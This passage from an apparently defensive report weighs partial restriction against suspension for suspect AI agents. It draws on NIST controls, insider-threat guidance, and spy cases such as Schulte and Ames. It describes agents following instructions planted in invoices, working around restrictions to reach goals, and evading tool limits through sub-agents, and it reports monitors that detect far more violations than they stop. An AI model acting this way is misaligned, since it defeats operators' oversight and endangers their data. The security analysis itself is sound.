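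Frequent freezes can also weaken the policy. If 96% of them are unnecessary, the finance department will press for a less sensitive detector or a quicker release, and, judging by Axelsson's operators, the security team will stop taking the alarms seriously. One safeguard, taken from the plans for far larger emergencies in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is to keep each measure against a hostile system in force until somebody has verified that the threat is over. Even the mildest level of response in those plans includes isolating the affected system as well as watching it more closely.

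Saltzer and Schroeder described the dilemma in 1975 but did not resolve it. An owner who realises that a file is sensitive may not want to let a user finish with it, but withdrawing access immediately may severely disrupt the user's work. With an agent, the operator can often deal with the two harms separately. The finance department can cut off the invoice agent's access to supplier files and e-mail within seconds of an alarm, but let it finish the payment drafts for which it has already read the files. A clerk can then check the drafts, including the reference fields, and delete any false ones before the nightly run.

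## How security rules treat people who lose duties but keep access

Employers had to choose between partial and full restriction of people long before they used AI agents. A bank that suspects a trader, or a weapons laboratory that worries about a technician, can assign that person other work, bar them from certain rooms and systems, or send them home. Governments and regulators have turned much of this experience into written rules. These generally require employers to reduce a person's access when they reduce that person's duties, but they differ in what triggers the change and how soon it must happen. The general-purpose rules are weakest when an employee is only under suspicion.

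### What the NIST controls require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, is the catalogue from which American federal agencies select their security measures. Each measure, called a control, has a code and blanks for details such as time limits, which the organisation fills in. The catalogue is in its fifth revision. NIST issued a minor update in August 2025, but its list of changes includes none of the controls in this table.

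| Control | When it applies | What the organisation must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS-5, personnel transfer | Someone moves to another post | Confirm that the person still needs their existing access, and change it to fit the new post | The organisation's choice, counted from the formal transfer |
| PS-4, personnel termination | Someone leaves | Disable the person's access | The organisation's choice |
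| AC-2(13), high-risk individuals | The organisation discovers a significant risk | Disable the person's accounts | The organisation's choice, counted from the discovery |
| AC-6, least privilege | Always | Allow only the access that assigned tasks need | None |
| AC-6(7), review of privileges | At regular intervals | Check that people still need their privileges, and remove those they don't | The organisation chooses the interval |

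The control leaves so many blanks that two organisations can follow it and behave very differently. Some bodies therefore fill in the blanks for others. FedRAMP, which vets cloud services for American federal agencies, allows 24 hours for the actions that follow a transfer, according to Cloudaware's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer*.

AC-2(13) is the NIST control closest to the problem of a suspect agent. It calls for disabling a person's account when "reliable evidence" indicates that they intend to use their access to cause harm, or that adversaries will cause harm through them. The second group can include innocent people, such as an employee whose password was stolen. An agent that follows instructions planted in an invoice is much like that employee, and the control would disable its account without anyone having to determine what it intended.

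AC-6 covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", so it already applies to an invoice agent. A related control, AC-3(8), concerns the delay between revoking access and the revocation taking effect. In NIST's example, an administrator removes a user from a group, but the user keeps access to a file until they next try to open it. Organisations that need immediate revocation must find another way to achieve it if their systems cannot provide it.

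### How old access piles up

Suppose a clerk maintains supplier records in a finance department, so she can create suppliers and edit their bank details. When she moves to payments, she gets the right to approve payments in her first week because she can't do the job without it. Nobody removes her old rights, since they cause no trouble and her former team still calls her with questions. She can now create a fake supplier and pay it, which neither job alone would have allowed. Organisations separate duties to prevent such combinations, and NIST has a control for this too, AC-5.

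Security staff call this build-up privilege creep. Much of it happens because people complain about a missing permission but nobody complains about a surplus one, as Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out about permission lists. Responsibility for the review can also be vague. Tarleton State University's *PS-5* assigns it to the owner of the information, the employee's former manager "and/or" the new one. The former manager knows what the clerk could open but no longer supervises her, and the new manager may not know that the supplier database exists.

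One remedy is to attach permissions to jobs instead of people, which NIST calls role-based access control. The clerk's access then changes with her duties, provided the administrator removes her old role when assigning the new one. Otherwise, her rights pile up as before. NIST also warns that a role may include more access than the job needs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *How to protect your organization from insider threats* advises employers to revoke access when a user no longer requires it, "such as when they move to a different team".

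These controls handle ordinary job changes better than suspicion. According to the discussion in *PS-5 Personnel Transfer*, an online copy of the control, PS-5 applies to permanent or extended transfers. If a company takes a clerk off payments for two weeks while auditors read the logs, she has arguably not transferred. AC-2(13) doesn't clearly apply either, because one odd log entry is hardly reliable evidence that she intends harm. That leaves AC-6, under which she should lose her payment rights the same day, since her assigned tasks no longer need them. But AC-6 has no deadline, and the periodic review that should catch violations may be months away.

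NIST offers a milder measure for weak evidence only in the case of repeated failed log-ins. An organisation may then put the account into a lockdown mode with limited capabilities instead of locking it completely. It could use a similar mode for other kinds of suspicion, but it would have to write that rule itself.

### What the CERT guide advises

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has collected more than 3,000 cases of harm by insiders, meaning people who have or had authorised access. It publishes the lessons in its CERT *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. The seventh edition (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) recommends strict access controls and monitoring for privileged users, such as system administrators. It also suggests a separate acceptable-use policy for these users, which the employer should reaffirm with them at least once a year.

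When an employee's behaviour causes concern, Gardner and colleagues suggest evaluating the person's access to critical information and the network, reviewing logs of their recent activity, and offering help such as a confidential assistance programme. Reassignment is not among these steps, and the guide mentions it mainly as a danger, because disruptive employees can move between positions and leave the record of their behaviour behind.

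The guide recommends that the personnel department set out proportionate disciplinary consequences in advance, and that these apply to managers too. In some of its cases, employers overlooked an employee's minor violations and the employee later committed worse ones. For departures, the guide recommends a comprehensive termination procedure with a checklist. The checklist matters because a departing employee may have access to many systems, and whoever forgets to revoke access to one usually gets no reminder.

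### The Human Reliability Program and security clearances

The US Department of Energy links duties and access much more closely. Its Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear explosives or the most sensitive category of nuclear material. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, a supervisor who reasonably believes that such a person is unreliable must immediately remove them from these duties and block their access to the areas that hold the material. The supervisor must also notify the responsible official within 24 hours. Grounds for removal can include threats of violence, recurring financial irresponsibility and moodiness.

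The ban on entry covers both escorted and unescorted visits. An escorted technician is in roughly the same position as an agent whose every action needs a clerk's approval, and the programme doesn't allow that arrangement for someone under suspicion. This fits its definition of access, which includes being close enough to steal or damage the material "in spite of any controls". The definition depends on what a person could do, so a change of job title doesn't affect whether they have access.

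The older text of *Removal from HRP*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, has the rule on removing duties and access together in section 712.19. A 2018 rewrite moved the rule to section 712.13(f), and section 712.19 now covers what happens after removal. Removal is "an interim, precautionary action" and is not in itself cause for loss of pay or benefits. The official must notify the person in writing within five business days. If the official concludes that the person still meets the requirements, the person returns to work. Otherwise the case goes to more senior officials, who can reinstate the person, extend the removal (for example, while the person completes medical treatment), or revoke their certification.

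The programme can act on fairly weak evidence because the immediate consequences for the person are mild. Continued pay makes a suspension less harmful to the employee and so lowers the threshold for imposing one, but the employer still has to find somebody else to do the work.

The programme also allows partial restrictions, mainly for medical problems. A doctor can recommend limiting someone's work instead of removing them from the post. Anyone whose confirmed breath-alcohol result is 0.02% or higher must go home and may not perform these duties for 24 hours.

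The programme could still be given an expiry date. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set it to expire after five years unless the department extended it. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew that rule in July after receiving adverse comments, but a parallel proposal with the same aim remains.

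Suspending a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information, works the other way round, because the person loses access first and then has to stop any duties that depend on it. People in the Human Reliability Program need the department's "Q" clearance. If security staff suspend it, the person must be temporarily removed from the post. An official must also immediately notify the manager responsible for the post so that the manager can limit the person's access, because recording a suspension in a personnel file doesn't stop someone from entering buildings or using accounts.

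Returning to nuclear duties takes two decisions. Even if a review resolves the concerns about someone's clearance, the programme may still refuse to certify them for those duties. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) rewrote the rules partly to clarify that the two reviews are separate.

### Required absence from sensitive bank posts

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (SR 96-37, 1996) applies a similar combination to people whom nobody suspects. Banks should keep employees in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfers, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, because most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer to be continually present. For example, a trader who hides a loss behind invented deals has to keep replacing those deals before anyone tries to settle them. Mayer Brown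 (2022) notes that New York's banking regulator also set out such expectations in 1996, after illegal activities caused significant trading losses.

The Federal Reserve states that banks must also deny absent employees remote access to systems and records "for the policy to be effective". Colleagues must not carry out an absent employee's instructions either, since that would let the employee stay in control. The absence must last until all pending transactions have cleared, and another employee must do the absent person's daily work, which is how irregularities come to light.

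Small banks may rotate assignments continuously instead. Management can also grant exceptions, but it must document them and tell internal auditors about them. The Federal Reserve's October 2025 revision of the guidance only removed references to reputational risk, so the rule on remote access still applies.

### Leaving access in place to gather evidence

The main exception to these rules is an investigation that the suspect must not notice. Cutting off a suspect's access warns them and stops investigators from learning what they take and who receives it. The FBI kept Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents who spied for Moscow, at work under surveillance before arresting him, as the next section describes. AC-2(13) allows some time for such an operation because the organisation sets its own deadline for disabling the account. The Human Reliability Program requires the supervisor to remove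 the person immediately, which leaves no time for one. That seems right when the possible harm includes the theft of nuclear material.

The general rules for monitoring staff set most of the conditions on such surveillance. Gardner and colleagues advise employers to have lawyers check that all monitoring is legal and to apply it consistently under written policies. They exclude from monitoring an employee's private communications with doctors and lawyers, and federal employees' communications with an inspector general. Employers also must not target someone's messages merely because they made a legally protected disclosure of wrongdoing. In the European Union, employers may have to give staff additional notice that they monitor e-mail, which makes secret surveillance harder.

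NIST adds that organisations should assess and document the privacy risks of monitoring accounts. It also says that system administrators, lawyers, personnel managers and the officials who authorise access should coordinate closely before disabling a high-risk person's account. Leaving the account open deserves at least as much scrutiny. An employer could follow the Federal Reserve's treatment of exceptions and require a written decision that internal auditors know about.

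These conditions protect the suspect and make somebody accountable, but they do little to limit the harm. As with the invoice agent, watching a suspect is much easier to justify once the most sensitive data is out of reach. Investigators should quietly remove the most valuable files, perhaps under cover of routine maintenance. They should also have somebody monitor the account live who can close it at once, because reading the logs only each morning may give them good evidence of a theft but too late to prevent it.

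### Fairness and the risk of provocation

Suspicion often falls on innocent people, and plausible warning signs may mean little. An earlier CERT study found that 30% of insiders who had sabotaged computer systems had been arrested before. Gardner and colleagues point out that a 2011 study found that about 30% of all American adults have been arrested by age 23. An employer who restricted everybody with an arrest record would therefore harm many innocent employees and probably catch few saboteurs.

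The Human Reliability Program protects people mainly after it has removed them. Revoking a certification requires a report that a government lawyer has reviewed, and the person can request a hearing, but officials must resolve any doubt about eligibility against the person. The older rule required the supervisor to give the person written reasons for the removal within 24 hours. The current rule allows the official five business days and requires only notice of the removal itself, so someone who has done nothing wrong may spend a week not knowing why they were removed.

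Required absence avoids much of this unfairness because it applies to everyone in a sensitive post. A trader on leave has no reason to feel accused, nor colleagues to gossip. But the leave follows a schedule, so it may come months too late to stop a particular theft.

A visible demotion can also create the danger it was meant to reduce. Gardner and colleagues list diminished authority or responsibilities among the unmet expectations that make employees disgruntled, and disgruntlement recurs in cases of computer sabotage and workplace violence. They describe a lead software engineer at a government agency who learned that her employer planned to demote her, cut her pay and outsource her project. While she still controlled the project, she wrote its code obscurely to undermine the handover. She later resigned, taking an encrypted copy of the source code and deleting the only other known copy.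 The agency could no longer fix bugs in a safety-related system, and she took nine months to give up the encryption key.

In another of their cases, a government network administrator threatened a co-worker, and his employer reassigned him to a different project. He was the only person with the network passwords, and he refused to hand them over. His employer dismissed him and had him arrested, but it remained locked out of its main network for nearly two weeks and lost between $200,000 and $900,000.

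Both employers changed or planned to change a person's duties while that person still had sole control of something essential. The cases are therefore at least as much a warning about residual access as about demotion. They suggest that an employer should make sure someone else has the passwords and a copy of the code before announcing bad news, and should cut off access no later than the announcement. They can't show how often demotion leads to sabotage, because the collection includes only incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable, and so leaves out employees who lost responsibilities and caused no harm.

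### What carries over to AI agents

An operator can adopt the Human Reliability Program's central rule almost unchanged by requiring whoever takes an agent off a task to revoke the access the task required in the same step. Some banks already apply their staff access rules to agents, as a later section describes. Privilege creep is likely to affect agents as it does people. If the company gives the invoice agent a new key for every new task and never withdraws the old ones, the agent will eventually be able to create a supplier and pay it, like the clerk who changed jobs.

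The Federal Reserve's rule against passing on instructions also has an equivalent for AI agents. A suspended invoice agent may have left notes in shared memory or requests in another agent's queue, and the other agent could act on them after the suspension. The company has to clear or hold these messages as well as revoke the suspended agent's credentials.

Required absence might work even better for agents than for bankers. Every few months, the company could withdraw the invoice agent's keys and have a clerk, or an agent built on a different model, process the invoices. If the first agent had been altering records each night to hide a false payment, the discrepancy might appear within days. The absence would have to last until the slowest check was complete, which could mean waiting for suppliers' monthly statements. It would probably reveal nothing about leaked bank details, because a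 leak requires no further action once the data is out.

Fairness places fewer limits on restricting agents than on restricting people. An agent has no salary, career or reputation to lose, so an operator can act on slight suspicion without offering it a hearing. The operator can also erase the agent's memory once investigators have a copy, whereas a suspended clerk still remembers the bank details she has read. But mistaken restrictions still harm the people who rely on the agent's work. If the agent uses an employee's own account, suspending that account also locks the employee out, and colleagues may blame her for what the agent did. Giving the agent a separate identity avoids most of this problem.

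Time limits written for people are far too long for agents. FedRAMP allows 24 hours after a transfer, which may be reasonable for a clerk who would need weeks to read every supplier file, but the invoice agent could copy all the files six times in that period. The limit for agents should be seconds or minutes, so in practice software has to revoke the access.

Operators also cannot count on monitoring to deter an agent the way it can deter an employee, especially if an attacker controls the agent. An employee who knows that the company is watching has reason to fear dismissal or prosecution, so monitoring can prevent some thefts even if nobody reads the logs in time. Leaving a suspect agent's access in place under observation is therefore riskier than doing the same with a person, unless the monitoring system can block an action before it takes effect.

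The risk of provocation is harder to compare between people and agents. The CERT cases involve pride, pay and resentment, so they give no reason to expect an agent to retaliate when it loses a task. An agent may still work around a restriction, without any resentment, because the restriction keeps it from reaching its goal. Only experiments on agents can show how often this happens.

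## Cases of people whose duties were cut while their access stayed

Court records and official inquiries describe four Americans who lost duties or moved to other work but could still reach secret files. Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira used that access to leak. Aldrich Ames kept spying for Moscow, though he had less to sell. Robert Hanssen also kept some access, but the FBI already believed he was a spy when it deliberately moved him, and it arrested him about five weeks later.

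### Joshua Schulte (CIA, 2016)

Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA and helped administer the network where he and his colleagues built them. In March 2016, after a long feud with another developer, managers moved him to a different branch. Nobody suspected him of leaking at the time. He lost his old projects and his administrator rights over them, but kept his administrator powers over the wider system. In April he used those powers to restore his rights to one of the projects.

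His managers noticed and warned him. They also decided that developers should no longer administer the network, a much better response than the warning. But the staff who withdrew the rights overlooked one way into a server. In the *Schulte Trial Transcript*, from his first trial in February 2020, a witness described records of Schulte logging in to a server as an administrator on 18 April 2016. Two days later, according to the prosecution, he used his remaining access to copy the unit's archive of hacking tools from a back-up, then deleted records of what he had done. Prosecutors argued that he acted out of anger at how his managers had treated him.

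The CIA learned of the theft when WikiLeaks began to publish the files as "Vault 7" on 7 March 2017. Schulte had copied them ten and a half months earlier and had resigned in November 2016. He denied the theft, and his first jury could not agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in July 2022 of what prosecutors called the biggest theft of classified information in the agency's history, according to an Associated Press report that the blogger Dissent (2022) relayed in *Software Engineer Joshua Schulte Convicted In Biggest Theft Ever Of CIA Secrets*. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for other crimes.

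The CIA tried to match Schulte's access to his new job, as NIST's control on transfers requires, but failed because it removed only the access it knew about. An internal CIA review in October 2017 found that users shared administrator passwords and could open old data indefinitely. Because passwords were shared, the CIA may have been unable to list everything Schulte could reach. According to CPO Magazine, poor access control was common to this theft and the earlier leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden.

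### Jack Teixeira (Massachusetts Air National Guard, 2022–23)

Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence wing on Cape Cod. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the job gave him access to a top-secret network so that he could keep it running. It did not require him to read the intelligence on it. The FBI believes he started posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, as early as February 2022, at first as paragraphs he had rewritten.

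His colleagues caught him looking at intelligence, or using it, four times:

- In July or August 2022 somebody saw him reading intelligence on top-secret websites. His supervisor heard about it but put nothing in writing.
- On 15 September a colleague saw him copy something from an intelligence product onto a sticky note. Superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had shredded it. They ordered him to stop taking notes on classified information and to stop all research for which he had no need.
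- On 25 October he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others with what seemed to be top-secret information. He claimed that it was also publicly available. He received a second order to stop.
- On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again.

After the fourth incident, more senior squadron members learned of three of the four incidents. They gave security officials a much milder version of events and did not pass on the memos, so the officials took no further action.

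The orders took away only Teixeira's permission to read intelligence. He kept his network account and his night shifts. When the unit had no mission at night, he was one of three people in a building where top-secret material lay in open storage. Their main job was to check the heating and cooling system and answer the phones, and maintenance work could leave any of them alone for hours. The unit had no controls on what they printed.

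Around January 2023, Teixeira began posting photographs of whole documents, some marked top secret. He reportedly feared being caught transcribing at work, so he took the documents home and photographed them there. The September order against taking notes may have encouraged this change, though the Inspector General does not draw that connection. If it did, the order made the leak worse, because a photograph shows far more than a paraphrase and is harder to dismiss as made up.

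FBI agents arrested him on 13 April 2023, almost seven months after the September order and ten weeks after the last incident. He pleaded guilty the following March and received a 15-year sentence in November 2024.

Three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain deliberately withheld what they knew. Some of those who knew most feared that security officials might "overreact". The Air Force Inspector General concluded that if any of them had reported it, officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and ended the leaks several months earlier. Formal discipline was also slow, because Teixeira was on federal duty and his local superiors had to coordinate any punishment with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland. Some supervisors seem to have preferred an informal memo.

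This suggests that having only drastic responses available is risky. Supervisors who expect the official response to ruin a colleague may settle for a reprimand, which feels proportionate but leaves the colleague's access unchanged. A milder official option might have led Teixeira's supervisors to report him. His job was to maintain the network, so blocking his account from the intelligence sites should have disrupted little or none of the unit's work. In the expected-loss formula, C was close to zero and H was very large, so scoping his access would have been right at almost any level of suspicion.

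Many of his colleagues did not see his reading as a breach, because they believed that a top-secret clearance and a network account entitled a person to look at anything on the network. The unit had encouraged this belief by inviting its computer staff to weekly intelligence briefings, so that they would understand why their work mattered.

The Air Force later imposed much heavier restrictions on others in Teixeira's wing. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reports that the Air Force disciplined people from sergeants to colonels, relieved the wing's commander, and took the whole intelligence group off its mission after Teixeira emerged as the source of the leak. Other units were still doing the group's work that December, eight months after his arrest.

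### Aldrich Ames (CIA, 1991–94)

Ames began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985, while he worked on Soviet counterintelligence. He betrayed almost all of the CIA's Soviet sources, ten of whom were executed. Most of this damage happened before anyone suspected him, so better restrictions in the 1990s could not have prevented it, though they could have limited what he gave away afterwards.

The first tip that pointed directly to Ames came in November 1989, when a colleague reported that he seemed to be living beyond his means. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year and had paid $540,000 in cash for a house.

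Over the next two years the CIA moved him repeatedly, mostly because he was bad at his job, and several of the moves gave him access to new secrets. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes these moves. Before he left his post running operations in Czechoslovakia, he sat on a promotion panel, where he could read the personnel records of every operations officer of a certain grade. In October 1990 the head of the Soviet division, who distrusted him, pushed him out to the Counterintelligence Center, where he had access to data on almost every double agent the United States controlled. His new superiors knew of the doubts about him but thought they could manage the problem. In September 1991 he returned to the Soviet division for three months.

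In a December 1990 memo, an investigator urged a quick background check on Ames because his superiors could not keep limiting his access without making him suspicious. The investigator evidently believed that effective limits were in place, but Ames could identify the double agents at the time. The CIA Inspector General also reports that the agency once widened Ames's computer access even though managers had expressed concern about his trustworthiness. Ames said he was surprised to find files on double agents when he logged in.

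In December 1991 the CIA moved Ames to its Counternarcotics Center, where he stayed until his arrest. The two inquiries explain the move differently. The Senate committee says this was apparently the first assignment that took the security concerns about him into account. The CIA Inspector General says the Soviet division had asked for a programme to work with the former Soviet states against drugs, and Ames then worked on it. Nobody told the Center's managers that he was under investigation until shortly before the FBI took over the case in 1993, and nobody asked them to limit what he could read.

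Moving Ames to other duties still reduced the harm. In August or September 1992, he complained to the Russians that "my lack of access frustrates me" and recalled how easy it had been to hand over cables. Because it comes from the spy himself, this complaint is the best evidence in the four cases that changing someone's duties can help even when nobody reviews their access. But Ames could gather enough to keep spying. In August 1992 he prepared information on the CIA's operations in Moscow and its plans to recruit Russian officials, and in March 1993 he enclosed various classified documents with a letter about the agency's budget and personnel changes. When the FBI searched his office that June, it found about 144 classified documents, most of which had nothing to do with his official duties.

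Ames's access grew again in the autumn of 1993, when a change in the CIA's computer systems let him read additional classified information. Terminals at the Counternarcotics Center could also copy files to floppy disks, a function the CIA had disabled on comparable networks elsewhere. Ames downloaded operational cables and finished intelligence reports that were only marginally related to his work. He never delivered them to the Russians, but only because he happened not to meet them in person between November 1993 and his arrest. An operator who has correctly scoped an AI agent faces the same problem whenever somebody upgrades a tool or connects a new database, and should check the restriction again after every such change.

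Ames at first kept his access because nobody reviewed it. From 1993, according to the CIA Inspector General, the CIA deferred to the FBI and left his access in place to avoid alerting him and to help gather evidence. Agents tapped his phone, searched his rubbish and put a tracking device in his car, but the computer change that widened what he could take still went ahead during this surveillance. The FBI arrested him on 21 February 1994 because he was about to leave for an official conference in Moscow, and it could not postpone the trip again without making him suspicious. By then he had spent 26 months in the counternarcotics job, and more than four years had passed since the first tip.

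The CIA was stricter with another suspect, an employee of the Soviet division whom it investigated in 1988 for spending far more than his or her salary. The money came from a spouse's inheritance and the case proved unrelated to the lost sources, but the CIA removed the employee from sensitive operations anyway. Ames falsely attributed his own money to a wealthy wife, yet the CIA gave him more access.

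The number of suspects was part of the difficulty. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team counted 198 employees with access to the betrayed operations and chose 29 of them for priority attention. If exactly one of the 29 was the spy, the average suspicion was about 3.4%, slightly below the 4.3% for the invoice agent after one alarm. The CIA could hardly have suspended all 29, but it could have checked what each could read. The Senate committee recommended such a review whenever an employee is suspected of espionage, followed promptly by limits on access that do not reveal the investigation. It also recommended telling the person's current and prospective supervisors.

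### Robert Hanssen (FBI, 2001)

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and worked mainly in Soviet counterintelligence. He spied for Moscow intermittently from November 1979, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). Late in 2000, the FBI obtained a file from a Russian source that contained a recording of Hanssen's voice and a plastic bag with his fingerprints. This was much better evidence than the CIA had against Ames in 1991, and the FBI mainly needed to catch Hanssen in the act.

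In mid-January 2001 the FBI moved Hanssen from a liaison post at the State Department to a new job at its headquarters. It had created the job so that it could watch him every day without telling him why. The move also reduced his access to counterintelligence files.

He carried on spying. According to the FBI affidavit published by CBS News, he checked a signal site used by Russian intelligence many times in December, January and February. On 18 February he left a package of classified documents for the Russians in a Virginia park, where FBI agents arrested him and recovered the package. He had been at headquarters for about five weeks and under investigation for about three months.

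The FBI could be ready because it knew that Hanssen and the Russians had agreed to make one full exchange a year in that park, on 18 February. An operator watching a suspect AI agent will rarely know when and where the next leak will happen.

The new job also made Hanssen suspicious. In a letter he left with the package, he complained that he had been promoted to a post with nothing to do, away from the information he used to see, and wondered whether his spying was the reason. A disguised restriction may therefore protect an investigation for only a few weeks, and would have been a poor way to contain Ames for two years.

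Only the last weeks of the Hanssen case are a good example of restriction. A commission led by William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA, was shocked by how easily Hanssen had stolen material. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals* notes that the FBI had failed to restrict about 500 sensitive cases properly. After the Inspector General's review, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that Hanssen had betrayed dozens of spies and informants by the time of his arrest, and that at least three of them were executed. He was also within two months of mandatory retirement, so the FBI had nearly run out of time.

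### How the cases compare

| Person | What raised suspicion | What he lost | What he could still reach | What he did with it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte | A feud, then restoring his own rights to a project | His old projects and most of his administrator rights | A server, as an administrator | Copied an archive of hacking tools | Weeks from transfer to theft; ten and a half more months until the CIA knew |
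| Teixeira | Reading intelligence and taking notes outside his job | Permission to do either | Everything he could reach before | Posted text, then photographs of documents | Almost seven months from the September order to arrest |
| Ames | Unexplained wealth and access to the betrayed operations | His work on Soviet cases | Files beyond his counternarcotics work, and more from autumn 1993 | Passed on documents and downloaded others that he never delivered | 26 months from transfer to arrest |
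| Hanssen | A file from a Russian source | His liaison post and regular access to counterintelligence files | Some classified documents, under surveillance | Left a package that the FBI recovered | About five weeks from transfer to arrest |

In the two longest cases, the people who controlled access did not know about the suspicion. Teixeira's colleagues kept the details from the security officials who could have closed his account, and CIA investigators did not tell Ames's managers at the Counternarcotics Center why he might need watching. In Hanssen's case, the FBI suspected him and could decide where he worked and what he saw. A company can easily repeat the failure in the Teixeira and Ames cases with an AI agent if the finance department notices the odd e-mail but doesn't tell the team that administers the agent's keys.

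Schulte's case does not fit this explanation, because his managers knew that he had abused his access rights, had the authority to remove them, and acted quickly. But they had no reliable list of what he could reach. Telling the right people therefore works only if they also know which access to remove.

The time it took to arrest somebody is also a poor measure of the time available to prevent harm. Schulte copied the archive in one evening, and nothing the CIA did in the ten and a half months before publication could have brought the files back. Teixeira and Ames leaked in instalments, so cutting their access at any point would have prevented some of the leaks. An AI agent that can copy 2,000 supplier files in an afternoon is much more like Schulte.

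### Larger numbers and missing cases

The CERT guide draws on Carnegie Mellon's collection of insider cases, which held more than 700 cases in 2011. That year, Carnegie Mellon's researchers reported that many of the insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. They recommended that employers search the logs for large transfers by departing staff in that period.

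None of the four cases fits this pattern well. Schulte copied the archive almost seven months before he resigned, and Teixeira and Ames were still in their jobs when the FBI arrested them. A company that examined the logs only around departures would have missed all of these thefts while they were happening. Motive partly explains the difference. Many of the thieves in the collection stole shortly before leaving because they wanted something to take to a new employer, whereas Ames needed to keep his job to keep selling secrets. Employers should probably look just as closely at the weeks around a transfer or a loss of duties, though one case like Schulte's is weak evidence for a rule.

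Nor does the 2011 finding mean that many leavers steal, because the collection leaves out employees who did no harm.

The same gap makes it impossible to work out from such cases how often partial restriction succeeds. Suppose agencies partially restrict 1,000 suspects, 10 of whom would otherwise steal secrets. The restrictions stop eight of them, the other two steal, and each theft leads to an inquiry. Anybody reading the inquiries would see partial restriction fail in every case, although it stopped 80% of the would-be thieves. If the restrictions had stopped nobody, there would be ten inquiries instead of two, but the apparent failure rate would still be 100%. The number of inquiries doesn't help either unless somebody also counts the restrictions.

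Successful restrictions rarely become public, and those that do may come out by accident. In 1988 the CIA took an employee off sensitive operations, which the public knows only because the inquiry into Ames had to explain why investigators lost a year on someone else. It is unclear whether this restriction was a success, since the employee may never have posed any danger.

Undetected thefts distort the record in the opposite direction, because some restrictions that seem to have worked may have failed without anyone noticing. The CIA acknowledged in its 2017 review that if the files Schulte took had gone to a hostile state instead of appearing on the internet, it might still not have known about the loss.

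Some mistaken full suspensions also go unrecorded. Before the FBI identified Hanssen, it spent years investigating Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer. The CIA put him on leave in 1999, and he stayed away for well over a year while Hanssen continued to spy. His suspension is public knowledge because Hanssen's arrest cleared him so publicly. Most people suspended by mistake are not cleared this way, so the harm done by excessive restriction is probably even harder to count than the harm done by too little.

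The CIA Inspector General had a similar problem with Ames's drinking, because there are too few spies to calculate a useful correlation between spying and alcohol abuse.

To measure how well partial restriction works, someone would have to record every restriction when it begins, including those on people who turn out to be harmless, and then track what access each person kept and what happened next. Security agencies are unlikely to publish these records. Researchers can come closer to measuring this with AI agents by giving the same agent the same task hundreds of times under different restrictions and counting the leaks.

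## Experiments on restricting AI agents

Experiments on AI agents suggest that a restriction works far better when software outside the model enforces it than when someone only tells the agent about it. They help less with choosing between partial restriction and suspension, because most measure only how often an attack succeeds. None measures how often a suspect agent leaks data after losing its duties but keeping its data access, though a test with a smart-home assistant comes fairly close.

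### Restriction in steps

MI9, the framework from Barclays that keeps termination as a last resort, has four milder levels of restriction. Wang and colleagues designed them for agents that are in the middle of a task:

- More monitoring. The agent keeps all its access, but the system records more of its actions and adds human checks on high-risk decisions.
- Limits on planning. The agent may finish its current task but cannot set itself new goals until somebody has reviewed the case.
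- Limits on tools. The system revokes whole categories of tools and, where possible, substitutes safer versions. An agent that could change records can then only read them.
- Isolation. The agent moves to a controlled environment where its tools return realistic but fake responses, so investigators can see what it would have done next.

Only isolation would clearly keep the invoice agent away from real supplier files. Limits on planning would still let it finish the task that raised the alarm.

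A sample policy for an investment bank applies the levels to a research agent. An unusual pattern of data access leads to more monitoring, confidential information in a client's report leads to limits on tools, and an attempt to contact somebody outside leads to isolation. Under a policy like this, the invoice agent could open many supplier files and keep its full access until it tried to send one. That is acceptable only if the system blocks the message before it leaves.

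When MI9 restricts a parent agent's tools, it can also revoke the same permissions from any agents the parent has started, so the parent can't get around the restriction by delegating to them.

Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios from banking, drug development, law and other fields. One Gemini model wrote the scenarios, another wrote the logs, and a separate instance of the first model scored the results. By this measure, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but stopped 57.8% of attempts before they were complete. Two systems that combined ordinary monitoring software with a policy engine stopped 11.6% and 2.0%.

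The difference between detecting a violation and stopping it matters most for leaks. If the violations were attempts to e-mail supplier files, MI9 would detect nearly all of them, but about 42% would still go out.

Synthetic scenarios can test whether a set of rules covers many kinds of misconduct, including rare ones, but they can't show how a real agent behaves after losing a tool, because no real agent lost one in this evaluation. A real agent might carry on with the rest of its work or look for another way to write to the database, and a log invented by a language model is weak evidence for either. The mix of scenarios also makes MI9's false-alarm figure, the share of its alarms that were false, lower than it would be if attacks were rare. About two-thirds of the scenarios contained an attack, compared with 1 session in 1,000 in the invoice example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that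 MI9 still needs validation in live systems and tests by attackers who target MI9 itself.

The "risk-adaptive quarantine" recommended in *SoK* also lowers an agent's autonomy in response to suspicion, but the survey did not test it. For drills that time an automatic stop, the survey suggests staging harmless incidents, such as an endless loop, and reporting the slowest cases as well as the median. An agent that usually stops within two seconds but occasionally takes ten minutes could do most of its damage in the slow cases, which the median would not show.

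### A trust score that recovers

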